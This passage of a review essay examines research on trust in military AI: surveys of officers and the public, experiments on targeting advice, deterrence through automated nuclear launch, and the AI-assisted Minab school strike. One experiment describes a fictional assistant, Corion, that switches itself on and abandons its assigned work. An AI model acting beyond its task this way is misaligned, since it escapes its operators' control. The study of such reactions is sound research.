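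These comparisons are harder to interpret than Lushenko's because each item differs from the others in several ways. Only the last item explicitly excludes human intervention. Respondents may have pictured a human supervising the jamming drones, in which case they rated no clear example of non-lethal autonomy. The last item also describes a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues suspect that people would object more to an offensive one.

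None of the six uses is ordinary logistics. The closest is planning evacuation routes, which is also the only use whose stated purpose is to keep people safe. An army usually looks for the enemy's supply routes in order to attack them, even though finding them sounds like support work.

The share of people who rated none of the six uses because they could not assess them ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. People with strong objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the published averages may overstate support somewhat.

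### A firm principle and a softer judgment

Respondents' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.17 in Germany and 6.05 in the United States on a seven-point scale. The same publics rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention at 4.15 and 4.31. Some people who agreed with the "never" statement must have found this example at least partly acceptable. They may have thought of the enemy units as vehicles, or made an exception for defence.

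Jungherr and colleagues combined that statement with two similar ones to measure principled opposition to lethal autonomy. This opposition barely predicted people's overall support for the six uses. Support was only 0.02 points lower among respondents whose opposition was one standard deviation stronger, roughly the gap between a typical respondent and a fairly strong objector. For autonomous lethal force alone, support was 0.17 points lower.

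General optimism about AI predicted support far more strongly. People one standard deviation more convinced that AI benefits society rated military uses 0.63 points higher, nearly as large as the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated uses. Greater willingness to use military force added 0.23 points. Respondents who know little about military systems may be rating the AI they know from daily life. If so, a popular chatbot or a scandal involving civilian AI could shift support for military AI even if armies don't change how they use it.

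Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were somewhat more supportive.

### Why worry about AI goes with support for its military use

People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. For each standard deviation of perceived risk, support was 0.13 points higher for military use in general and 0.19 points higher for autonomous lethal force.

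One explanation they offer is a security dilemma, in which each state arms because it fears that others will. Someone who thinks AI is dangerously powerful may conclude that her own country needs it too. Another is that people who follow AI closely expect both large benefits and large risks from it. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but researchers could test them by telling some respondents that rival armies had given up a system and seeing whether the worried ones still wanted it.

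Another possible explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make answers to unrelated questions rise together. The researchers also found, again contrary to their prediction, that people with more confidence in the international order tended to be more supportive. Even people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle tended to be slightly more supportive of the non-lethal uses. A tendency to choose high numbers would help produce all three results, though it may not fully explain any of them.

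The risks respondents rated were also mostly civilian: whether AI would destroy jobs, manipulate voters, take control of people's lives or threaten humanity. Fearing these is different from fearing that a particular weapon will turn on its own side, so the finding does not show that operators would welcome a machine they found threatening.

### Reliability, accuracy and blame

The officers in Lushenko's study trusted autonomous systems less, but people can distrust such systems without expecting them to fail. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) describe three experiments on a representative sample of the US public. Participants' trust in a system's reliability changed little between full human control and full machine autonomy, but their interpersonal trust, the kind people normally place in one another, fell as autonomy rose.

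The distinction may explain part of what the war college officers said. Lushenko defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, but he asked for a single rating, which officers could lower for other reasons. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", to make up for having no one to blame.

Zwald and colleagues found that when a drone's mistake killed civilians, people blamed its operator less if the drone had been more autonomous. This could give operators a bad reason to be more comfortable with autonomy. It also matters to anyone who wants public support for a rule that holds commanders responsible for whatever they delegate.

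Accuracy has a more consistent effect on the public. Lushenko cites an earlier study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka in which the risk of hitting the wrong target reduced Americans' support for autonomous weapons more than anything else. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

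Zwald and colleagues relate their findings to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that invokes the "public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Supporters of a ban say that autonomous weapons offend that conscience. Most people endorse the principle behind a ban, but their support for particular weapons depends on the expected errors, so public opinion is a less stable basis for the argument than the answers about principle suggest.

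### How large the effect of function is

The two main studies agree more closely than their different questions would suggest. Jungherr's seven-point scale spans six points, so dividing his differences by six puts them on Lushenko's scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the public preferred using AI to find supply routes over finding targets by .04, and finding targets over destroying them without human intervention by .09. Lushenko's officers preferred intelligence collection over strikes by .07 and shared control over full autonomy by .09.

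In Lushenko's results, a machine's function has a modest effect on stated trust, about as large as the effect of its supervision, accuracy or regulation. Heavy civilian casualties have a much larger effect. Outside an experiment, a machine's function and the casualties it causes are usually related, so these results probably understate how much people care about what a machine does.

A list of permitted functions alone looks like a poor way for a government to win officers' trust. Lushenko's results suggest that officers could trust a supervised, precise strike system at least as much as an unsupervised, imprecise system for collecting intelligence. If the effects simply add up, moving from moderate to maximum precision raises trust by .11 and keeping a person in shared control raises it by .09, while switching from intelligence collection to strikes lowers it by only .07.

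No study here varied how many functions a machine performs, so none can show whether trust falls as a system takes on more work of the same kind. Lushenko's design could test this by adding one attribute, the number of support tasks the software performs. Supply sergeants would be better respondents than future generals, since they would have to decide each morning whether to check the orders.

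## How military personnel act on AI advice about targets

What people say about AI can be a poor guide to how they use its advice. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, scored 0.61 on an index of trust in AI that runs from 0 to 1. Civilians of similar age and education scored 0.59. Yet when both groups identified aircraft with help from an adviser, the cadets changed their answers little more than half as often, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found in *What is Human in Judgment?*

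Four sets of experiments have recorded how people respond to AI advice about targets. All test decision support systems, so they provide little evidence about how people would supervise an autonomous weapon. Their results seem to conflict. Israeli military personnel were wary of an AI that proposed strikes, while American civilians often gave in to a robot whose advice was random.

### Advice that people could not check

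Legal scholars often assume that officers will approve whatever targets a machine proposes. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, tested this with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (University of Haifa, 2025), they wrote that people might either defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer human analysts because nobody can hold an AI to account.

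*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which the researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) says that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This is algorithm aversion, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

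Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between the AI and the human officers. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, these "explainable AI" features led to more thoughtful evaluations. But a higher approval rate does not show that people judged the strikes better. An explanation can help an officer notice a mistake, or it can make the machine more persuasive. Researchers could separate the two effects by including some recommendations they knew to be wrong. Useful explanations would lower approval of those and raise approval of the sound ones.

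Civilians in the United States behaved very differently in a simulated drone campaign. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

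When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answers in 58.3 percent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on their first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Over the whole task, the students' accuracy fell about half as much, because the robot agreed with them in the other rounds and they almost never changed those answers.

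When two observers disagree on a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to go with the one who is right more often. The students rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, so a student who believed the robot was right 70 percent of the time had good reason to switch to its answer. Her mistake was believing the robot was that accurate. Participants got no feedback on their own accuracy or the robot's, yet the online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

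The robot's human qualities made little difference to how often people changed their answers. Online participants reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when a talking, gesturing humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. An ordinary military display might therefore have a similar influence, but Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task did not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on trained people.

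### Advice that people could check

In a May 2025 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets from a compulsory West Point course identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, they completed ten test rounds, each with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most test rounds, after the cadet answered, an AI or a human analyst gave its own identification, and the cadet could keep or change her answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".

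For comparison, the researchers used 702 respondents from a 2022 nine-country survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. The table shows how often each group changed its answers.

| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

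(The paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, 14 and 23 percent, so the comparison between the groups is more dependable than the levels.)

The cadets cared much more about whether the adviser had been tested than about whether it was a machine. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so the extensively tested adviser was wrong about as often as the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is sensible when the claim reflects a real test record, but the result does not show that they could recognise an unreliable adviser whose record looked good.

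Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both figures. That is consistent with the paper's statistical model, which predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

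The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The size of these figures suggests that they include every round in which someone kept their answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. About 50 of every 100 easier rounds would bring correct advice, and at that rate a cadet would already be right in about 38 of them. A cadet could accept every useful correction and still be counted as rejecting correct advice in 38 percent of rounds. The paper's evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice is therefore much stronger than its evidence that they rejected good advice.

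Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their military education, but accept that they cannot prove it. The public sample answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and got only 52 percent of the practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing. The gap between the groups remained, however, after statistical adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. Trust in AI, as the questionnaire measured it, did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

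AI advice had no clear effect on Australian trainee officers, who had an even better view of their targets. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 trainees play a gunner who controls a weapon by remote camera and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which someone appeared with a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. In August 2024, 54 trainees saw clear footage, and a month later the other 27 saw a darker, blurred version.

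| Labels on the clip | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool, and that the briefing had warned trainees that labels could be wrong. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake, even though later labels were often correct.

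The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. When the blurred footage showed a man in military clothing with a rifle, the researchers' model gave an 87 percent chance of a correct decision with incorrect labels and a 70 percent chance with no labels, but even that difference was not statistically significant. Trainees also said the labels influenced them more when the picture was poor.

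The trainees were often wrong to trust their own eyes. When the footage was clear, the labels were incorrect and the man wore military clothing, the model estimates that trainees decided correctly 94 percent of the time if he held a rifle but only 32 percent if he held an oddly shaped camera, so they usually shot the man with the camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions overall, and most trainees felt sure they had chosen well even when they had not.

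Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless infer that the trainees were reluctant to fire, because on the clear footage they were 96.1 percent correct when holding fire and 68.9 percent correct when shooting. These figures agree with the model only if they are the percentages of decisions to hold fire and decisions to shoot that were correct. If so, nearly a third of the shots were at unarmed people, which does not suggest reluctance to fire.

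### Over-trust and under-trust

The experiments do not measure the same mistakes, because they differ in what a well-judged response would have been.

| Experiment | Over-trust | Under-trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli targeting aid | Approving a strike on the AI's word but not on an analyst's | Approving a strike on an analyst's word but not on an equally reliable AI's | Under-trust, if the AI was as reliable as the analysts |
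| West Point | Dropping a correct answer for wrong advice | Keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice | Little over-trust among cadets; under-trust unclear |
| Australian trainees | Following a wrong label against the evidence of the footage | Ignoring a correct label that would have prevented a mistake | No clear effect; some signs of under-trust |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Giving up an answer for random advice | Impossible, since the advice deserved no weight | Frequent over-trust |

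Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much participants could see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown symbol, whereas the cadets and the Australian trainees could keep looking at the aircraft or the gunman. Participants also had different opportunities to notice the adviser's mistakes. The Australians could see when a label was wrong, and the cadets at least learned from practice rounds how good they were without help, but Holbrook's participants learned nothing about their own accuracy or the adviser's.

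The options participants had also mattered. Israeli participants who doubted the AI could refuse to approve the strike without endangering civilians near the target. Holbrook and colleagues removed that safe option by telling participants that enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians.

Whether people follow AI advice may depend on the task at least as much as on military training. Civilians in Kahn's study followed wrong advice much less often than those in Holbrook's gave in to the robot. The two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. The same officer could therefore override a correct label on a clear video and later accept a bad recommendation because she had no way to check it.

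### Soldiers with real equipment

All of these participants sat at a screen or beside a robot, with no lives at risk. The US Army has tried to measure trust in more realistic conditions. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events that ranged from a table-top war game to live fire. They filmed soldiers planning and carrying out missions with armed drones and four-legged robots, and asked them to compare the machines with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire.

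In one live-fire event, researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with varying success. This is a good way to test whether soldiers' trust depends on a drone's reliability, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. In another event, a four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers aligned its weapon and completed a round of practice.

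Mezzacappa and colleagues checked whether questionnaire answers that should reflect trust rose and fell together. Some did not, and the researchers concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They had not finished analysing the recordings when they published. The recordings would be more useful than another survey because they could show whether a soldier who praised a drone in the questionnaire kept checking on it during the mission.

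### Whether high stakes make people careful enough

Some evidence suggests that people take more care when an error could kill civilians. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the AI when expected collateral damage was high. Holbrook's participants were less likely to reverse an answer when they had first judged the people in the photograph to be civilians, so they were harder to persuade to attack than to hold back. But everyone in Holbrook's task faced the same grave stakes and still gave in to the robot more often than not, so high stakes alone did not make them sceptical enough.

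Being careful is also different from telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI proposes 100 strikes, 10 of them mistaken, and three groups of officers review them.

| Reviewers | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Mistaken share of all approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 10% |
| Wary | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 10% |
| Discerning | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 3% |

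The wary officers refuse three mistaken strikes and 27 sound ones that the trusting officers approve, and each strike they do approve is as likely to be a mistake as one the trusting officers approve. The discerning officers approve more strikes than the wary ones and make a third as many mistakes. Algorithm aversion of the kind the Israeli researchers found could produce the results in the second row. Officers need independent evidence about each target, and enough time to use it, to achieve the results in the third.

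Distrusting a system's advice can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Even discerning reviewers can let through many errors if the software proposes enough targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. If 5 percent of all proposals were mistaken, and reviewers accepted 8 percent of those, the rate at which the cadets accepted wrong advice, the human-led process would lead to one mistaken strike every two or three years and the AI to about 73 a year. These figures assume that reviewers check the fiftieth target of the day as carefully as the first, which deadlines may make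 harder.

There may also be fewer people to check the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues write that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the AI-based Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Shereshevsky is more worried about lawful strikes than about mistakes. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. AI removes some of that restraint, even if every recommendation is accurate and every officer is careful. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered presuming an AI-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that his argument about restraint is theoretical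 and that armies bent on destruction might cause it without AI.

Orders can also override an individual's caution. Early press accounts of Israel's Lavender described operators approving its suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with aversion to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues think operators probably had more than seconds to decide, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, an experiment on individual officers would miss the commanders' choice, which mattered most. Kahn and colleagues also argue that in armed forces generally, procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants would cause errors even if no operator had any automation bias.

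An operator's wariness of AI advice may stop some bad strikes, but it is a weak safeguard because it depends on the evidence she can see, the number of targets she has to review and the orders she has received. An army that relied on human approval to make AI targeting safe would have to control all three.

### From targets to supplies

Each of these experiments keeps the function fixed and varies something else, such as the source of the advice, the quality of the picture or the adviser's record. They therefore cannot show whether the same person would trust an AI more for logistics than for targeting. Lushenko's survey did compare functions, but it recorded only what officers said.

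People may be less wary of AI in supply work, since wariness in the Israeli results grew with the expected harm. That could make automation bias more common there. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports Annett and Giordano's warning that a reliable system makes its users careless. However, the cadets resisted wrong advice well when they could check it, as supply staff often can.

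Researchers could test whether supply officers check AI advice about logistics less carefully than advice about targets by giving them two versions of the same interface. One would recommend a route for a fuel convoy and the other a target for a strike, with the same error rate, amount of evidence to check and time to decide. If officers accepted more wrong routes than wrong targets, an army that used AI only for logistics would need its officers to check supply orders more carefully than they would be inclined to.

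## Whether wider autonomy makes an AI system seem threatening or urgent to act on

An army might start with software that orders spare parts, then let the same system schedule repairs, dispatch trucks, rank targets and launch drones. With each addition, its operators might plausibly trust it less, find it more threatening and feel more urgency. No published experiment or wargame appears to have varied the range of functions given to a military AI and measured all three reactions. The evidence comes from studies that measured one or two of them, and from accidents.

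Some studies come fairly close to testing whether wider autonomy makes an AI system seem threatening or urgent to act on. Jungherr and colleagues varied both the AI's task and the human role, but asked only how appropriate each use was. Zwald and colleagues varied autonomy and measured support, trust and blame. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a game in which a commander gets suggestions from two programs, DefenseAI and OffenseAI. The final questionnaire asked players how much they trusted each program and whether 30 seconds per decision was too short, but neither question measured how threatening the programs seemed.

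### An assistant that switches itself on

The best evidence that autonomy makes AI seem more dangerous comes from civilians who read about a fictional office assistant. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an AI that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. In one version, Corion could not turn itself on or act independently. In another, it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat.

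Participants then rated statements about AI in general from 1 to 7. Three were about harm, for example to future generations, and three were about banning advanced AI. Three of the four experiments varied autonomy. The table shows how much autonomy changed perceived harm, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. The paper reports the first figure, and the other two are estimates from the paper's test statistics.

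| Experiment | Participants | Increase in perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 254 | 0.28 | No significant change |
| Autonomy and sentience | 741 | 0.24 | No significant change |
| The same, without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" | 1,451 | 0.11 | No significant change |

Autonomy raised perceived harm each time, but only slightly. In the first experiment, the description moved Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale, while perceived harm rose by about half a point out of seven. An effect of 0.11 is even smaller. It means that a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would see more harm than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

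The study found no effect on support for bans, but it could have missed a small one. People who saw more harm in AI also tended to support bans, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.58. Even if seeing more harm caused that support, an increase of 0.11 in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably with 1,451 people.

The experiments also varied sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Describing Corion's moods and pleasures raised perceived harm when the text did not mention autonomy, but had no significant effect when the text also described autonomy. Across the experiments, the description first increased support for bans, then decreased it, then made no difference. When participants read only about Corion's feelings, their ratings of its autonomy rose by about 37 points out of 100. People may therefore find a machine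 that feels threatening partly because they assume it will act for itself. If soldiers make the same assumption, a supply agent with a name and a warm voice could seem more autonomous even if its functions stayed the same.

The experiments varied whether the assistant, Corion, chose its own goals. No army wants an agent that orders parts to do that. Both versions of Corion had the same job, so the experiments did not test the effect of the kind or number of functions. The questions about harm also concerned AI in general rather than a particular system.

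Pauketat and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Złotowski and colleagues (2017) found broader effects. Describing a robot as autonomous made people see more danger to human safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. It also increased their support for halting robotics research, whereas Corion's autonomy did not increase support for bans. Robots have bodies and can hurt people directly, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also asked different questions. Neither studied military operators, who might well see a capable robot as a threat to human uniqueness without expecting it to harm them.

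Small effects would be hard to detect among officers. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between two groups requires about 1,300 people in each. With 50 officers in each group, the difference would have to be about 0.56 standard deviations. Asking each officer about several systems, as Lushenko did, makes it possible to detect smaller effects with the same number of officers, but a survey of one war college class could still easily miss an effect of the size found for Corion.

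### Fear of an enemy's machine

An adversary's autonomous weapon can frighten people because they expect it to work. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, then a version in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened to answer such an attack with at least one nuclear weapon. For half of the respondents, Putin would make the final decision. For the rest, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected the attack.

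Respondents put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher when the system was automated than when Putin kept control. With the automated system, 20 percent strongly opposed using missiles or strike aircraft to defend Estonia, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has more reason to give way. Similarly, handing the launch decision to a computer makes it harder for a leader to back down.

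The automated threat did not make respondents see Russia as significantly more threatening than the human-controlled one did. Schwartz and Horowitz think any explicit nuclear threat already made respondents so afraid of Russia that their fear could not rise much further.

The first study probably exaggerated the difference, because its wording stated outright that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. A second study of about 1,060 adults dropped that wording, and a third used the milder version with 117 members of Parliament. All three studies found some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent.

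Schwartz and Horowitz also asked how likely Russia was to launch by accident, without any NATO attack. This question comes closest to perceived threat as defined earlier, because it concerns the machine exceeding its purpose. The public thought automation made an accident more likely, but automation made no significant difference to the answers of members of Parliament. Officers may not share the public's fears either.

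People act differently when they fear an enemy's autonomous system than when they fear their own. The British respondents could neither test the Russian system nor switch it off, so they could only avoid triggering it or prepare for war. An operator who fears her own air-defence battery can put it on standby, demand more testing or refuse to use it. Fear of the enemy's system may also increase support in her country for having its own, which would fit the finding that people who see more risk in AI are more supportive of its military use.

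A commander may also use autonomy to frighten the other side. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the US research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. Crews working alongside such systems might find the same settings reckless, though the published findings do not cover how crews would feel.

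### Pressure to fire and pressure to stop

The two Patriot friendly-fire accidents of 2003, described earlier, show the difference between feeling an urgent need to follow a machine's advice and feeling an urgent need to stop the machine. In the first accident, the crew had less than ten seconds, and any pressure was towards firing. In the second, only stopping the system would have helped, but the director had not intended an engagement and had little reason to feel any urgency before it began.

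Pressure to fire is especially strong when holding back could kill the crew. For example, an object on the radar might be a missile that would kill ten people at a battery, or a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. If the crew counts only expected deaths, firing leads to fewer of them unless the chance that the object is a missile is below one in six. A crew that has seen only the computer's warning can hardly become that doubtful in ten seconds. Following the warning may then be a reasonable response to poor information, even if it leads to a terrible mistake.

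A person can resist this pressure if she has an independent reason to doubt the machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning to his superiors. His job put a pause between detecting an attack and deciding how to respond. If the software had also alerted the leadership, his doubts would have come too late to keep the false warning from them.

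No one measured how urgent the situation felt in any of these cases, as distinct from how short the deadline was. An operator can feel no urgency during an emergency she has not noticed.

### How faster advice leaves less time to check it

Militaries often adopt AI to gain time, but checking its output can use up the time saved. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes this argument about nuclear early warning, where a missile usually lands within 30 minutes of launch. In a hypothetical case, a missile is 25 minutes away and analysts need six minutes to interpret the sensor data, which leaves leaders 19 minutes to respond. An AI interprets the same data in one minute, but if analysts then need eight minutes to check a system whose reasoning they can't follow, leaders have 16 minutes. Skipping the check would leave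 them 24 minutes, but they might be responding to a false alarm.

Amoroso and colleagues call a shortage of time inherent when a missile's flight sets the deadline, and induced when commanders create the deadline by expecting people to keep pace with software. Their example of an induced shortage is Israel's reported use of AI to propose targets in Gaza. An anonymous source told journalists that the work was "like a factory" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Output had risen from about 50 targets a year to 100 a day, according to the same reporting.

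Blame can add to this pressure. Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who overrides the software may be blamed if she is wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. An officer could therefore feel pressed to approve a target even when waiting until the next day would do no harm.

Much of the loss of checking time comes from having more targets per reviewer. Ten reviewers who each work 12 hours a day for five days can spend 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. One reviewer working the same hours could spend just over three and a half minutes on each. If software proposes ten times as many targets, keeping the same standard of checking requires ten times as many reviewers, unless the software also makes checking faster.

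Witnesses made a related argument on 16 September 2026 in the US House of Representatives, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) inquiry. Oliverio reports that they said a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Drawing on many wargames, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf of the U.S. Army War College (2026) warn that machines could rush people into decisions. These are informed judgments, but they don't show how much checking people give up when software speeds up the work.

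### The strike on a school in Minab

In the most serious recent case of hurried targeting, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against the country. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation. The Pentagon has not released its report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when the article appeared in September.

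The error began in the intelligence records. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that by 2017 walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database.

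Staff entered the site into the Maven targeting software along with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The officials said this shortened the schedule and created a sense of urgency. Much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, now took several minutes.

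The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sources familiar with its contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for the data.

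The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that published reports do not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The commander of US forces in the region said that people made the final decisions about what to attack. It is unclear whether slower work without AI would have prevented the strike. An officer working by hand from the same database would have started with the same false label, but might have had time to compare it with recent images.

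Other safeguards had weakened before the strike. Hegseth had cut most of the teams that worked to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site, which the officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of planning. The review was not required, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the error. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

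AI thus probably played an indirect role at Minab. Maven helped people move quickly through targets based on bad data, and some of those people may have thought it was checking the data. The urgency came mainly from orders and the size of the planned assault. Software that only supports decisions can therefore be part of a dangerously hurried process, even when no machine selects and attacks targets by itself.

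### What adding functions might change

Minab also suggests that operators may respond to the functions they imagine a system has. Some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, which it was not designed to do, and this seems to have made them trust it more, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. The new function may prevent mistakes, but it could also give staff more reason to stop checking the intelligence themselves.

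The evidence that wider autonomy lowers trust mostly concerns what a system does and how independently it does it, not how many functions it has. Lushenko's results don't indicate that an agent that orders parts would lose trust if it also scheduled repairs. If it did both well, success at one task might make operators more confident in its ability to do the other.

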